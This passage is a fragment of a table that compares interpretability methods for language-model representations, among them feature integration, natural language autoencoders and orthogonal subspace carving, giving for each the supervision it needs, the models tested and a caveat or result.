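| Feature integration | Only in the latents it combines | Nothing | OpenLLaMA-3B | Tests vary formality and emotion, which have no order |
| Natural language autoencoder | In the wording of the description | Nothing | Claude, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models | Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right direction |
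| Orthogonal subspace carving | In the directions that each role removes | Labels for roles and events | Random vectors and label classifiers, not language models | Matches 1,000 fillers to their roles with 99.77% accuracy |
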